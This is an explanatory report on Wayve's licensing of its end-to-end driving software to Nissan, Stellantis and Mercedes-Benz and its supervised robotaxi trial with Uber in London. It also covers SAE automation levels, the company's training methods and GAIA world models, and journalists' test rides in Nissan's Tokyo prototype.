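# Wayve's licensing of driving software to carmakers and its robotaxi plans with Uber

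## Driver assistance, driverless cars and what a carmaker licenses

Wayve is a London company, founded in 2017, that develops software for driving cars and licenses it to carmakers and fleet operators instead of building vehicles. By December 2026, Nissan, Stellantis (the group that owns Fiat, Jeep, Peugeot and Vauxhall) and Mercedes-Benz had agreed to put the software, the Wayve AI Driver, into cars for private buyers. None of those cars is on sale yet. Nissan plans its first for fiscal year 2027, according to Wayve (2026). Stellantis is aiming for 2028, starting in North America, and Mercedes-Benz agreed in September 2026 to launch within two years. Drivers of all these cars will have to keep watching the road. Passengers in London can already ride in Wayve-driven cars through Uber, which began offering trips on 3 September 2026 in a small fleet of electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Nordqvist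 (2026) reported in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* that a licensed driver stays behind the wheel, ready to intervene, and that Transport for London had approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial.

Wayve says a single underlying model can serve both family cars supervised by a driver and taxis with nobody at the wheel. The two uses place very different demands on the software, the vehicle and the people in it, which the industry describes with a scale of six levels.

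### Who watches the road

The engineering body SAE International launched the scale in 2014. The April 2021 edition, *J3016* (2021), divides driving into parts and sorts systems by which parts the human keeps. One part is steering and accelerating or braking. Another is noticing what is on the road and responding to it. A third is the fallback, which means dealing with what happens when something breaks or the car reaches the limits of the conditions the system was designed for. These conditions are called the system's "operational design domain" and might include certain roads, speeds or weather. The examples below come from PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public-education campaign.

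| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Human and system share | Human | Human | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Traffic jam chauffeur |
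| 4 | System | System | System | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | System | System | System | The same, everywhere and in all conditions |

The main change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, that person is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals, and has to catch the system's mistakes without waiting for a warning. At Level 3, the system monitors the road, and the person has to take over when alerted. SAE's example is a traffic-jam system that reaches a serious crash where emergency crews are directing all traffic off at the next exit. The system issues a request to take over, and the person becomes the driver again. At Level 4, the people inside are passengers and don't have to respond to such a request, because the system has to bring the car to a safe state on its own, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder, switching on the hazard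 lights and calling roadside assistance.

These are technical roles, and SAE does not use them to assign legal responsibility. For supervised systems, though, the law tends to match the table and hold the driver responsible. UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems" in the countries that apply it. UNECE (2024), the United Nations body that hosts talks on vehicle rules, writes in the regulation's introduction that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control".

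A level also describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so no road test can establish it. SAE says a system designed for Level 4 stays Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. The level of a London Mach-E with a licensed driver therefore depends on whether Wayve designed the system to run without one. A supervised Nissan that makes very few mistakes is still not a Level 4 car if its maker relies on the owner to catch the rest.

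### Why "Level 2++" is not on the scale

The three carmakers are buying what SAE classes as Level 2 systems. Level 2 covers both a car that holds its lane on a motorway and one that drives itself from a suburban garage to an office in town, provided a human supervises. Marketing departments wanted to distinguish the more capable systems, so the labels "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" came into use. SAE rules out such labels because qualified or fractional levels make it less clear what the driver does and what the system does.

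As a result, the terms are used loosely. Stellantis uses "Level 2++" for hands-free, door-to-door supervised driving on highways and in cities, while Wayve used "L2+" for much the same thing in February 2026. When Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz assistance system that November, *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) described it as SAE Level 2, while *Automomes Fahren*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, used "Level 2++" in its headline. Here the term means assistance that steers, brakes and follows a route in cities and on highways while the driver watches and stays responsible.

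*Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), a post on the Safe Autonomy blog, proposes a test for telling this apart from highway lane-keeping. A system that only follows one road, with or without lane changes, is Level 2, while one that can turn at a junction or use a slip road is Level 2+. The test works well because supervision gets hard at junctions. On a motorway, the driver mostly checks that the car stays in lane and slows for traffic. At a turn across oncoming cars, the driver has to guess whether the software is about to pull out, and braking after the car has lunged forward is much worse than never having started. A 2022 post on the same blog makes this point and adds that a competent driver isn't automatically competent at monitoring the software.

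Level 3 systems work on far fewer roads but require less of the driver there. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot is the standard example. According to Popa (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars*, German regulators cleared it for speeds up to 95 km/h in December 2024, letting the driver attend to something else, but only in the right-hand motorway lane, behind another vehicle and above 4 degrees Celsius. Systems with such narrow limits have been hard to sell. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* reports that by November 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW had both dropped Level 3 for the time being, while their assistance systems took on more and more tasks.

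A Level 2++ car and a Level 4 car may look the same from the outside, but the Level 4 car has no human to take over. Its software must therefore recognise the situations it can't handle, and its brakes, steering, power and computing must keep it safe after a part fails. A Level 2++ car can rely on the driver who supervises it for much of this.

People disagree about whether owners can supervise these systems reliably. The 2024 post argues that nobody can watch a nearly perfect machine for hours and then react in an instant, and that regulators should put Level 2+ in the same class as Level 3. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, takes a similar view in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It objects to amendments to Regulation 171 that let a car start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with hands off the wheel on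 motorways and hands on it elsewhere. ETSC points out that a camera can check that a driver is looking ahead but not that they are paying attention. Norway's delegate warned that the changes might bring assistance too close to automated driving, according to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's delegate asked for evidence that the earlier rules had proved safe enough, and the chair replied that the working party would welcome safety data from all delegations. The UN committee still adopted the amendments in June 2026. The concern about drivers' attention is well founded, but nobody in that exchange produced crash figures to show how large the problem is.

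### Two ways to build the software

Both supervised and driverless cars can run on either of two designs. In the *Driving Change* slides, Wayve's vice-president of product and delivery, Fabris (2025), uses the company's names for them: "AV1.0" for the conventional design and "AV2.0" for the end-to-end design that Wayve sells. The numbering makes Wayve's design sound more advanced, but the two designs do differ.

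London has many narrow streets where a stopped delivery van can block most of the lane while another car is coming the other way. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes the city's medieval layout as a maze.

In the conventional design, separate programs, called modules, each pass their results to the next. A perception module takes data from cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) and labels the objects in view, such as a van, an oncoming car or a cyclist. A localisation module finds the car's position on a high-definition map of the street's lanes, signs and signals, which engineers have prepared beforehand. A prediction module estimates where everything will be in a few seconds, including whether the van is queuing or parked. A planning module then applies its rules, one of which might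 allow the car to cross the centre line only if the obstacle has stood still for a certain time and the opposite lane is clear for a certain distance. A control module turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

If the car waits behind the van for ten minutes, engineers can inspect each module's output and find the fault. The perception module may have labelled the van correctly, for example, while the prediction module mistook it for queuing traffic. The design's weakness is that situations keep arising for which nobody wrote a rule. An oncoming driver may flash their lights and leave a gap, the van's driver may wave the car through, or roadworks may have moved the kerb since the team mapped the street. Developers must also map every new city and keep the map current.

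An end-to-end system uses one trained model in place of the conventional chain of modules. The model takes in camera images, the car's speed and its route, and produces a path for the next few seconds, which it updates as the scene changes. It was trained on a large body of recorded driving, which includes many stopped vans and what drivers did about them, such as edging out to see past, waiting or going through. The path it produces in this street comes from those patterns, not from a hand-written rule about vans. Auto Express listed the advantages of this design: no high-definition maps, a choice of sensors from cameras alone up to radar and lidar, and a lower cost than the conventional robotaxis in the United States.

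Faults are harder to trace in an end-to-end model than in a conventional system. If the car pulls out when it should have waited, engineers have no single threshold to correct. They have to look for the cause in the model or its training data, retrain the model, and check that the change hasn't made the car drive worse in other situations. In practice, the two designs overlap. Conventional systems have long used trained models to recognise objects, and a company can add hand-written safety checks to an end-to-end model.

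Wayve's best evidence that its software can drive without detailed maps is a 2025 tour in which it drove one model in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan without first tuning it to any of them. Wayve had no local driving data for 219 of those cities. The tour is good evidence that the software can handle unfamiliar streets under supervision. However, Wayve did not publish alongside those figures how often a person had to take over, so they don't show how the software would have performed alone.

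### What the licence covers and what the carmaker adds

A licence gives the carmaker the driving software and a set of tools. Wayve says the tools let it tune the driving to a particular vehicle and brand, learn from its own fleet, and evaluate the software in simulation. The software runs entirely on the car's own computer and sensors.

The carmaker is responsible for everything around the software. It has to build a vehicle whose steering and brakes accept electronic commands, fit the cameras and other sensors, and provide a computer powerful enough to run the model. It also has to give the driver a way to switch the system on and, in a supervised car, check that the driver is paying attention. In the Mercedes-Benz project, according to Popa, the two teams fitted Wayve's software to the carmaker's hardware, its MB.OS operating system and its map interfaces. Even a car that drives without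 high-definition maps needs a route to follow. Stellantis has its own platform for this, STLA AutoDrive.

Joining the parts takes the longest. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in the Stellantis announcement that the teams had a prototype running in less than two months. The announcement came in May 2026 (Tosiani and Piovaccari, 2026, *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch*), at least a year and a half before the first customer's car is due. A prototype only has to drive, but a production system also has to work in every car that leaves the line, even in rain or with a dirty camera, and fail in a way the driver can handle.

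Carmakers have traditionally handed much of this work to a "Tier 1" supplier, a large firm such as Bosch or ZF that sells them complete systems directly. The Tier 1 buys chips and sensors from other companies, loads the software onto the computer, connects it to the brakes and steering, tests the complete system and is responsible to the carmaker if it fails. A Tier 1 partner gives a young software company factories, a track record with carmakers and the staff to support a car for many years, but it also takes a share of the money and stands between the software company and its customer. Wayve licenses directly to carmakers, though when it opened a hub near Stuttgart in March 2025, it was looking for both carmakers and Tier 1 suppliers as partners. Chipmakers can also take over some of this work. Qualcomm (2026) offers its processor, its active-safety systems and the Wayve AI Driver as one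 pre-integrated package, so that a carmaker has less to assemble.

The carmaker is also responsible for getting approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) concerns the approval of vehicles, so Wayve cannot get its software approved once and then sell it for use in any car. Driverless cars come under a separate UN regulation, adopted in June 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027. It requires manufacturers to provide rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). A carmaker with approval for a supervised Wayve car therefore needs separate approval for a driverless one, even if both run the same model. In the United States, no authority approves a car before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal standards, and the safety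 regulator can investigate crashes and order recalls afterwards.

Liability depends on the level of automation. In a supervised car, the driver is responsible for the driving, and the carmaker is still liable for a defective product. In a driverless car, a company has to take responsibility for the driving. A carmaker's contract with Wayve would determine how the two divide the cost of a crash caused by the software. Stellantis and Wayve disclosed neither that division nor a price per car when they announced their partnership.

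### From investment to cars sold

Announcements about such deals tend to sound alike but commit the parties to very different things. An investment makes the carmaker a shareholder and may bring the two companies closer, but it doesn't oblige the carmaker to fit the software to any of its vehicles. Nissan, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz all invested in the $1.2 billion round that Wayve announced in February 2026.

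A memorandum of understanding is a statement of intent to work together. Wayve has one with the British government, which Just Auto reported creates no legally binding obligations and commits no public funding. Commercial memoranda can bind the parties on points such as confidentiality, but the ones Wayve has signed with carmakers and Uber leave the main contracts for later.

A definitive agreement is the binding contract, which would normally fix which vehicles get the software, when, at what price and who repairs faults. Nissan and Mercedes-Benz have signed such agreements, but it is less clear whether Stellantis has. *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026) counts the Mercedes-Benz contract as Wayve's third production deal for consumer cars in nine months, and that count must include Stellantis. Stellantis itself used weaker language, describing a "strategic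 technology partnership" under which it "plans to integrate" the software. The steps can also come in a different order, as Nissan signed its contract in 2025 and invested the year after.

Next comes the start of production, when the factory begins building cars for customers with the system installed. Carmakers plan for this date for years and sometimes miss it. Even after production starts, few cars may be sold with the software if it is an expensive option or comes on only one model. A car can also be sold with the hardware installed but the function switched off until a regulator approves it.

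The system that Germany approved in November 2026 gives an idea of how quickly driver assistance is being introduced. Ashby reported that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich would get it from December, and that Mercedes-Benz planned to launch it in Germany in the first half of 2027 and gradually extend it across its cars and vans. Mercedes-Benz has more than one supplier, and NVIDIA provides the software for point-to-point assistance in its CLA in the United States, so the German approval doesn't show how far the Wayve contract has progressed.

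## 2017 to 2024: Wayve turns from research to selling software

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in August 2017. Both had done doctoral research at Cambridge, Kendall in Roberto Cipolla's machine intelligence group and Shah under Zoubin Ghahramani, according to the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*. Big technology companies had just put billions of dollars into autonomous vehicles, Kendall told NBC New York, and most developers relied on detailed maps and hand-written rules. The founders bet that a car could learn to drive from data. Such a car could also be cheaper, because it would not need hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of sensors and computers.

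Shah ran the company at first and left in 2020, when Kendall took over as chief executive. In Sequoia Capital's autumn 2025 podcast interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said Wayve pitched its first investors on replacing the conventional chain of modules with a single neural network. He said people in the car industry objected that such a system would be unsafe and that nobody could tell what it was doing. Kendall thinks the second objection is much weaker now, although Nissan was still raising it in 2026.

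### Learning by imitation

The simplest way to teach a car to drive is to have it copy people. Engineers record the camera images at each moment of a human's drive, along with what the driver did next. A neural network receives the images and proposes a path. A training program then measures how far that path is from the one the driver took and adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the gap. It repeats this many times over all the recordings.

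Kendall said in the interview that Wayve gets its recordings from dashcams, delivery and other fleets, carmakers and robot operators. The recordings total tens or hundreds of petabytes. Most driving is uneventful, so the company uses software to search them for unusual scenes and situations its system handles badly, and concentrates training on those.

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, saw one big advantage in imitation, which is that developers can train the whole system towards a single goal instead of tuning each component. They also saw that nobody can record an expert in every situation a car might meet, and that experts don't all do the same thing. If half the drivers on a two-lane road keep to the left lane and half to the right, a network that minimises its average squared distance from all of them will steer along the line between the lanes. Developers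 can avoid this by designing the network to represent several possible paths and pick one.

A third problem is that a network can match human drivers almost perfectly on recorded data and still run off the road when it drives. In the recordings, a human keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so nearly every image comes from there. If the network makes a small error and the car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the camera's view is one that is rare in the training data. The next error is therefore likely to be larger, and to take the car to a position that is even rarer in the data.

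What matters most is whether the car can recover from situations a good driver would never have got into. Suppose the network makes ten decisions a second and makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions in familiar situations. In a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, the chance of a mistake is about 6%. If the car recovers at once, it makes an average of 0.06 bad decisions per drive. If every mistake leads to bad decisions for the rest of the minute, the average is about 18. With an error rate of ε and a drive of T decisions, the first average is εT and the second is about εT²/2, as long as mistakes remain uncommon. Doubling the length of the drive therefore roughly quadruples the number of bad decisions when the car doesn't recover. Real systems fall somewhere between the two cases.

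A network trained by imitation can also learn to continue the car's recent motion, if it receives that motion as input. This nearly always matches what the human driver did in recordings, but on the road it may leave a car standing at a light that has turned green. Researchers call this the copycat problem. It was still a concern in 2026, when KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day*, which shares its title with Wayve's paper, listed it as one of two key challenges in training driving models. KE:SAI released an open model in November 2026 with a three-stage training process meant to deal with both.

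Developers can supply the missing experience in several ways. They can shift a recorded image so that the car appears to have drifted, and pair it with the steering that would bring it back. They can also let the network drive under supervision and record how a person corrects it, which produces examples from the situations that the network's own driving creates. Wayve has also published research on two other methods. In reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and learns from the results. A world model predicts those results, so some of the practice can take place off the road. Wayve describes these methods separately in its papers, which do not give the proportions in which the commercial AI Driver combines them.

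### The 2018 experiment

For *Learning to Drive in a Day*, the team fitted a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram two-seat electric car, with one forward-facing camera, motors for the steering and brakes, and an on-board computer. The car had to follow the lane along 250 metres of private road. The network started from random parameters and had no map, no lane labels and no recordings of human driving.

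At each step the network received the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and target speed. Its reward was the car's forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took over and the attempt ended, so total reward was highest when the car drove as far as possible without help. Attempts also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h.

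The system had two parts that learned together, a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow from taking an action in a given situation, and an "actor" that chose the action the critic rated highest. The critic's value for an action was trained to match the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the value of the best action at the next step. With that factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as one now. After an intervention there is no next step, so the value drops to the immediate reward, and repeated updates spread the lower value back to the actions that led there. During training, the team added random variation to the steering and speed so that the car would try new actions. While the safety driver moved the car back to the centre of the lane, the computer ran 250 updates, which took about 25 seconds.

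The team had tuned these settings in a simulator with randomly generated country roads. On the real road, they compared two versions of the network with two simple baselines and reported the best result for each.

| Method | Training on the road | Interventions over 250 m | Average distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 34 | 7.35 m |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 | 22.7 m |
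| Learning from raw images | 35 attempts, 37 minutes | 1 | 143.2 m |
| Learning from compressed images | 11 attempts, 15 minutes | 0 | No intervention |

The best version trained in 15 minutes, over less than 200 metres of driving. It first compressed each image into a short list of numbers, so the actor and critic had much less to learn. The "day" in the title refers to the paper's closing question about what the method might do with more time.

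According to Kendall and colleagues, this was the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. It showed that a driver's interventions alone can be enough to teach a simple skill. However, the test was very easy. The car drove slowly on the same road it had trained on, and the team discarded an attempt when another driver wanted to use the road. The reward did not specify where the car should go, and the team noted that a car trained this way might avoid hard manoeuvres such as right turns in Britain.

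The method also gets slower as the driving improves, because interventions become rarer. A car that needs help every thousand kilometres produces very little feedback compared with one that needs help every seven metres, and letting it try random steering in traffic to get more would be dangerous.

### World models and the GAIA series

A world model takes the current scene and a proposed action, such as braking or steering left, and predicts what happens next. Developers can train or test the driving network on the predicted outcomes, even for actions that would be dangerous to try on a real street. Wayve put its first world model on the road in 2018. Kendall said that it had only 100,000 parameters and predicted an image of 30 by 3 pixels, but that the team could still use it as an internal simulator for reinforcement learning.

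Five years later, the predictions had become realistic video. *GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) used the approach behind language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text. GAIA-1 turns each video frame into 576 tokens, which are codes from a fixed vocabulary, each standing for a small patch of the image. It adds 32 tokens for a text description and two for the car's speed and the curvature of its path. A network then predicts the image tokens one at a time from everything that came before. In training, its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so the penalty is small when that probability was high and large when it was close to zero. The network works at 6.25 frames a second to keep the sequences manageable, and a second network turns the tokens back into smooth, detailed video.

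The training data consisted of about 420 million images from 4,700 hours of driving in London between 2019 and 2023. Hu and colleagues sampled rarer places, weather, speeds and steering more often than their share of the recordings, while still including common ones. The Decoder's *Wayve's GAIA-1 9B generates synthetic video to train autonomous vehicles* reported that the finished model had nine billion parameters, up from one billion in a version from that June.

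Given suitable actions, GAIA-1 could generate video of a car driving off the road, although this went beyond its training data. Developers could use such scenes to teach a driving network how to recover, which could help with the weakness of imitation. But generated video can look plausible and still be inaccurate. If the model gets the grip of a wet verge or the reaction of a cyclist wrong, the network will learn the mistake. This risk is greatest in rare situations, where there is the least real footage to check against. Kendall says synthetic data recombines and magnifies real data but does not replace it.

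Later versions covered a wider range of scenes and changed the model's main use. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that generates matching video for several cameras at once, with driving scenes from Britain, the United States and Germany. This matters for supplying different carmakers because the views from a car's cameras have to agree with one another and the cameras sit in different places on each car model. The most recent version, GAIA-3, came out in December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and Wayve trained it on roughly ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. Wayve built it mainly to evaluate driving software, and engineers can use it to create "what-if" versions of dangerous situations and to test the same software on different vehicles or under changed visual conditions.

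World models are no longer unique to Wayve. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, uses one to simulate rare events before its cars meet them (Waymo, 2026). Kendall also credits Wayve's world-model training with good driving habits, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the car has a clear view. He may be right, but human drivers do this too, so the car could have learned it by imitating them.

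### From delivery vans to carmakers

The company's early business was less settled than its technical plan. A $20 million funding round in 2019 paid for trials in central London. In 2021 Wayve began a 12-month grocery-delivery trial with the supermarket chain Asda. That year the online grocer Ocado also invested £10 million in Wayve and gave it access to delivery vans, which drove with safety drivers on board. Vans suited a young company because they collect data while covering the same busy streets every day. Prakash (2024) reported in *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion* that Wayve used driving data from both retailers.

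Kendall said in the Sequoia Capital interview that Wayve had tried several routes to market and had settled on carmakers only in the previous couple of years. The change was public by May 2024, when Wayve announced a $1.05 billion round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Nvidia joined as a new investor, and Microsoft, an existing one, also took part. Wayve had raised about $300 million before that. It said in the announcement that the money would help it launch its first products for production vehicles. It also said carmakers would be able to upgrade their cars from supervised "L2+" driving to Level 4 as its model improved (UK Tech News, *Wayve Technologies (t/a Wayve) secures £837 million Series C investment*, 2024).

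Investors backed this plan at a poor time for driverless cars. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had recalled its vehicles and laid off a quarter of its staff the year before, Prakash noted, and Apple had recently dropped its car project. A supervised product could earn Wayve money before anyone solved driverless operation. The promised upgrade to Level 4 would require backup hardware as well as a better model.

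Kendall's main argument for licensing is scale. The industry builds about 90 million cars a year, of which Tesla makes a couple of million, so most cars come from companies that might buy driving software. Many of their new models already have a powerful computer, cameras and radar all round, and sometimes a lidar at the front. Kendall estimates that such a set of sensors costs under $2,000. Wayve can therefore add its software without retrofitting its own hardware, and the carmaker can get the vehicle approved in different countries. Wayve gave investors a similar reason in February 2026, saying that working with carmakers and ride-hailing platforms lets it expand with "lower capital intensity" (quoted in CleanTechnica's *Wayve Attracts Fresh Investments From NVIDIA, Microsoft, Uber, & Mercedes*, 2026).

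Wayve's technical approach suits licensing because a carmaker's customers drive wherever they like, whereas a robotaxi company can choose a city and map it. Licensing also spreads the cost of training across partners. Kendall said that Wayve trains one large base model for all of them, then adapts it to each customer's sensors and computer. He said the base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost, time and effort.

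Adapting the model to a new country still takes some work. When Wayve moved from Britain to the United States, it needed hundreds of hours of local data to get within 10% of its best performance. Wayve needed far less data for Germany because the model had already learned to drive on the right, though the model had to learn not to turn right at red lights. Kendall said safety and smoothness carried over well, but signs, navigation and local customs were harder.

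Licensing has disadvantages too. Carmakers decide when a model goes on sale, which sensors it has and how many cars get the software. They also control the vehicles that would send data back, so Wayve has to negotiate for access that a company with its own fleet has automatically.

### Uber's first investment

In August 2024, Uber invested in Wayve through an extension of the May round. Transport Topics' *Uber Invests in Self-Driving Software Firm Wayve* reports that Uber did not disclose the amount, which it said was too small to require public reporting. The two companies planned to put vehicles running Wayve's software on Uber's network in several markets.

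*Wayve and Uber partner for automated driving* (Leggett, 2024) reported that Wayve would use Uber's support to speed up its work with carmakers on Level 2+ and Level 3 features for consumer cars, while developing Level 4 vehicles for later use on Uber. Carmakers would thus be the first customers for the software and eventually supply the vehicles for a driverless service, while Uber would provide the passengers. In Verdict's *Uber invests in Wayve*, Kendall also said he expected the partnership to "massively ramp up our AI's fleet learning", meaning that data from many vehicles would be used to train a shared model.

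It was less clear how a consumer car would become a robotaxi. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech* described consumer vehicles with Wayve's software that might one day operate on Uber. Leggett's account treated the consumer cars and the Level 4 vehicles as separate. The first approach would require a carmaker to build driverless-ready hardware into cars for private buyers, while the second would let it build a separate version for fleets. The 2024 plan also came before Wayve had a production contract with any carmaker.

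Waymo and Tesla depend much less on outside partners. Waymo runs its own paid ride service in about a dozen cities, according to Norihiko Shirouzu's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo combines end-to-end learning with maps and written rules, which it considers necessary for safety. It can open one area at a time and set the conditions in which its cars drive, but each new city requires cars, maps and staff.

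Tesla's driving software, which uses an end-to-end model and cameras as its only sensors, is closer to Wayve's. Tesla puts it in cars that it builds and sells itself, so it can choose the hardware, update the software and collect data without asking another company. By September 2026 it had a few driverless Cybercabs carrying paying customers in Austin, Texas, although The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi* reported that the launch was closed to the press and the public. Wayve could in principle reach many more cars than Tesla, but only if carmakers chose its software over developing their own or buying from another supplier.

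## 2025: Nissan becomes the first carmaker customer

Nissan, the first carmaker to choose Wayve, announced in April 2025 that the next generation of its ProPILOT driver-assistance systems would use the Wayve AI Driver from fiscal year 2027. Nissan would add its own Ground Truth Perception technology, which relies on a new lidar. According to CleanTechnica's *Nissan to Launch the Next Generation of Autonomous Driving Technology* (2025), Nissan expected software that learns quickly from large amounts of data to give its cars a lasting advantage. Nissan and Wayve signed binding contracts eight months after the announcement.

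### Why Nissan bought the software

The first ProPILOT, from 2016, kept a car in its lane on the highway and held its distance from the vehicle ahead. ProPILOT 2.0 added multi-lane driving, overtaking with the driver's approval, and some hands-off driving in 2019. Barretto describes both versions as rule-based in *Inside Nissan's next-gen AI self-driving tech*, and neither works in cities. To handle city streets, with their pedestrians, parked vehicles and delivery workers, Nissan would have had to write many more rules or train its own model.

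Tetsuya Iijima, the executive chief engineer in charge of the project, has led much of Nissan's driver-assistance work over more than 20 years. *Nissan's self-driving car took me on a drive around Tokyo* (2026) reports that he said Wayve's was the "system he was searching for". Iijima said in Auto Express' *Nissan Pro Pilot self-driving tech* that Wayve's model had needed four to five years of training to learn how the physical world behaves. The joint project had been running for less than two years when What Car?'s *Tackling Tokyo in a self-driving car* described it, so licensing probably saved Nissan several years.

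Nissan also needed to sell more cars. AP (2025) reported in September that the company had lost money in the April–June quarter after a loss-making fiscal year. It had cut jobs and appointed a new chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, to attempt a turnaround, while US tariffs were hurting the whole Japanese car industry. The new ProPILOT was meant to revive sluggish sales by making Nissan's cars more appealing, according to Jiji Press' *Nissan's Next Driver Assist to Be Available across Lineup* (2025). A licence suits a company in this position because Nissan shares the cost of training the software with Wayve's other customers.

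Other carmakers can license the same software from Wayve, and Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz signed up within a year of Nissan's contract. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Autohersteller wollen ab 2027 selbstfahrende Autos mit Level 2++ in Japan* that Japanese carmakers as a group plan to launch Level 2++ cars from fiscal 2027. Nissan's system may therefore be unusual for only a short time.

### The Ariya prototype

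Nissan demonstrated the system in central Tokyo in September 2025, using Ariya electric SUVs fitted with 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar. A box on the roof holds the lidar and four of the cameras. Three radars are in the front bumper and two in the rear. The car has no high-definition map and takes its route from Mapbox, an ordinary navigation service. The system reassesses its surroundings every 100 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

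The prototype is a Level 2 system. Nissan (2025) warned in its September release that the driver may have to intervene immediately and that the system does not work in all weather, traffic or road conditions. Reports differed on whether the driver had to hold the wheel. Leussink (2025), in *Nissan showcases assisted driving system using UK startup Wayve's technology*, wrote that drivers had to keep their hands on it, while Jiji Press (2025), in *Nissan Unveils Hands-Free Driving Tech for Urban Areas*, called the system hands-free. AP photographed Iijima with his hands off the wheel, and in December Nissan and Wayve confirmed that the production system would allow hands-free driving.

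Iijima thinks the technology is capable of Level 4. In The Drive's *Nissan Says Its Next-Gen ProPilot Is As Good as a Human Driver*, he said Nissan will sell it as Level 2++ because of liability and because some countries have no legal framework for Level 4. However, Nissan also says the prototype may need a person to take over immediately, which a Level 4 system cannot rely on. Passengers also cannot tell from a smooth ride whether a car has the backup hardware for driverless operation.

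### What journalists saw in Tokyo

In September 2025, AP's reporter saw the Ariya brake for red lights, pedestrians and other cars. More journalists rode in the prototype in 2026, usually with Iijima in the driver's seat. Auto Express, The Drive, Barretto and Edmunds' *An AI-Powered Nissan Ariya Drove Me Around Tokyo* all reported that the Nissan engineer never had to take over.

At one junction, the car had to turn right across three lanes with a bus blocking the view, and waited until the bus had moved and there was little oncoming traffic. At roadworks, a worker with a lit wand held it back for what seemed to The Drive's reporter "like an eternity". It then drove through the single open lane while a cement truck reversed into the closed part of the road. When a pedestrian ran onto a crossing during the Edmunds ride, the car braked hard, then began to creep forward just before the pedestrian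 had cleared the road, as many human drivers would. Barretto's car waited at a green light for a woman who was hurrying over the crossing and about to pass in front of it.

Most of the criticism was that the car drove too cautiously. What Car?'s reporter would sometimes have driven more assertively, and The Drive's reporter noticed the car stopping a few feet early at some lights. Auto Express found the braking too heavy at times, but was more worried when a Mazda drifted towards the Ariya and touched the solid centre line, and the Ariya did not react. That may have been right, since the Mazda did not cross the line, but the reporter could not tell whether the software had detected the Mazda and classed it as harmless, or had not detected it at all. In July 2026 Nissan's technology chief raised the wider problem that it is hard to see how the software makes decisions.

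These rides are weak evidence of reliability. The Ariya made about 30 practice runs through the Ginza district to prepare for them, and had completed more than 100 runs by the time Auto Express took part. Iijima said the hardest part of the preparation was teaching the software Japanese road signs, because most of Wayve's training data came from London. Edmunds' reporter noted that the engineer entered a preselected route, so the rides took place in real traffic but did not test how the software handles unfamiliar streets. Nissan also paid for The Drive's travel and accommodation.

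The rides were also short. Auto Express put its ride at 15 km, so four rides of that length would total 60 km. If the system needed help once every 20 km on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of covering 60 km without an intervention. The car therefore probably doesn't need help every few kilometres on this route, but the rides were too short to show whether it needs help once a week or once a year, which matters a great deal to an owner who has come to trust it.

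Iijima, Nissan's chief engineer, seemed to trust the system completely. Although Nissan requires the driver to watch the road throughout, he spent part of the Auto Express ride looking over his shoulder at the reporter, who wrote that he "pays the car minimal attention". Ordinary owners will have less training and won't have the big yellow kill switch that The Drive's reporter saw on the prototype's centre console.

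### Wayve's model and Nissan's lidar

Wayve supplies the trained model, while Nissan integrates the system and develops the control software that makes the car steer, brake and accelerate. According to Barretto, the Wayve AI Driver sits between the sensors' input and the controller's output, so it does the work of the separate perception, prediction and planning modules in a conventional system.

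The model relies mainly on cameras. Nissan's contribution to safety is Ground Truth Perception, which it said in April 2025 would dramatically improve collision avoidance, according to Just Auto's *Nissan to launch next-gen ProPILOT in FY2027*. A key part of it is the roof lidar, which can detect objects further away than the cameras can and is most useful at high speed and at night. Iijima, who calls the lidar "our insurance", told Auto Express that it picks up small hazards at 150 metres and large ones at 300 metres, whereas cameras can see only 50 metres ahead on an unlit American interstate.

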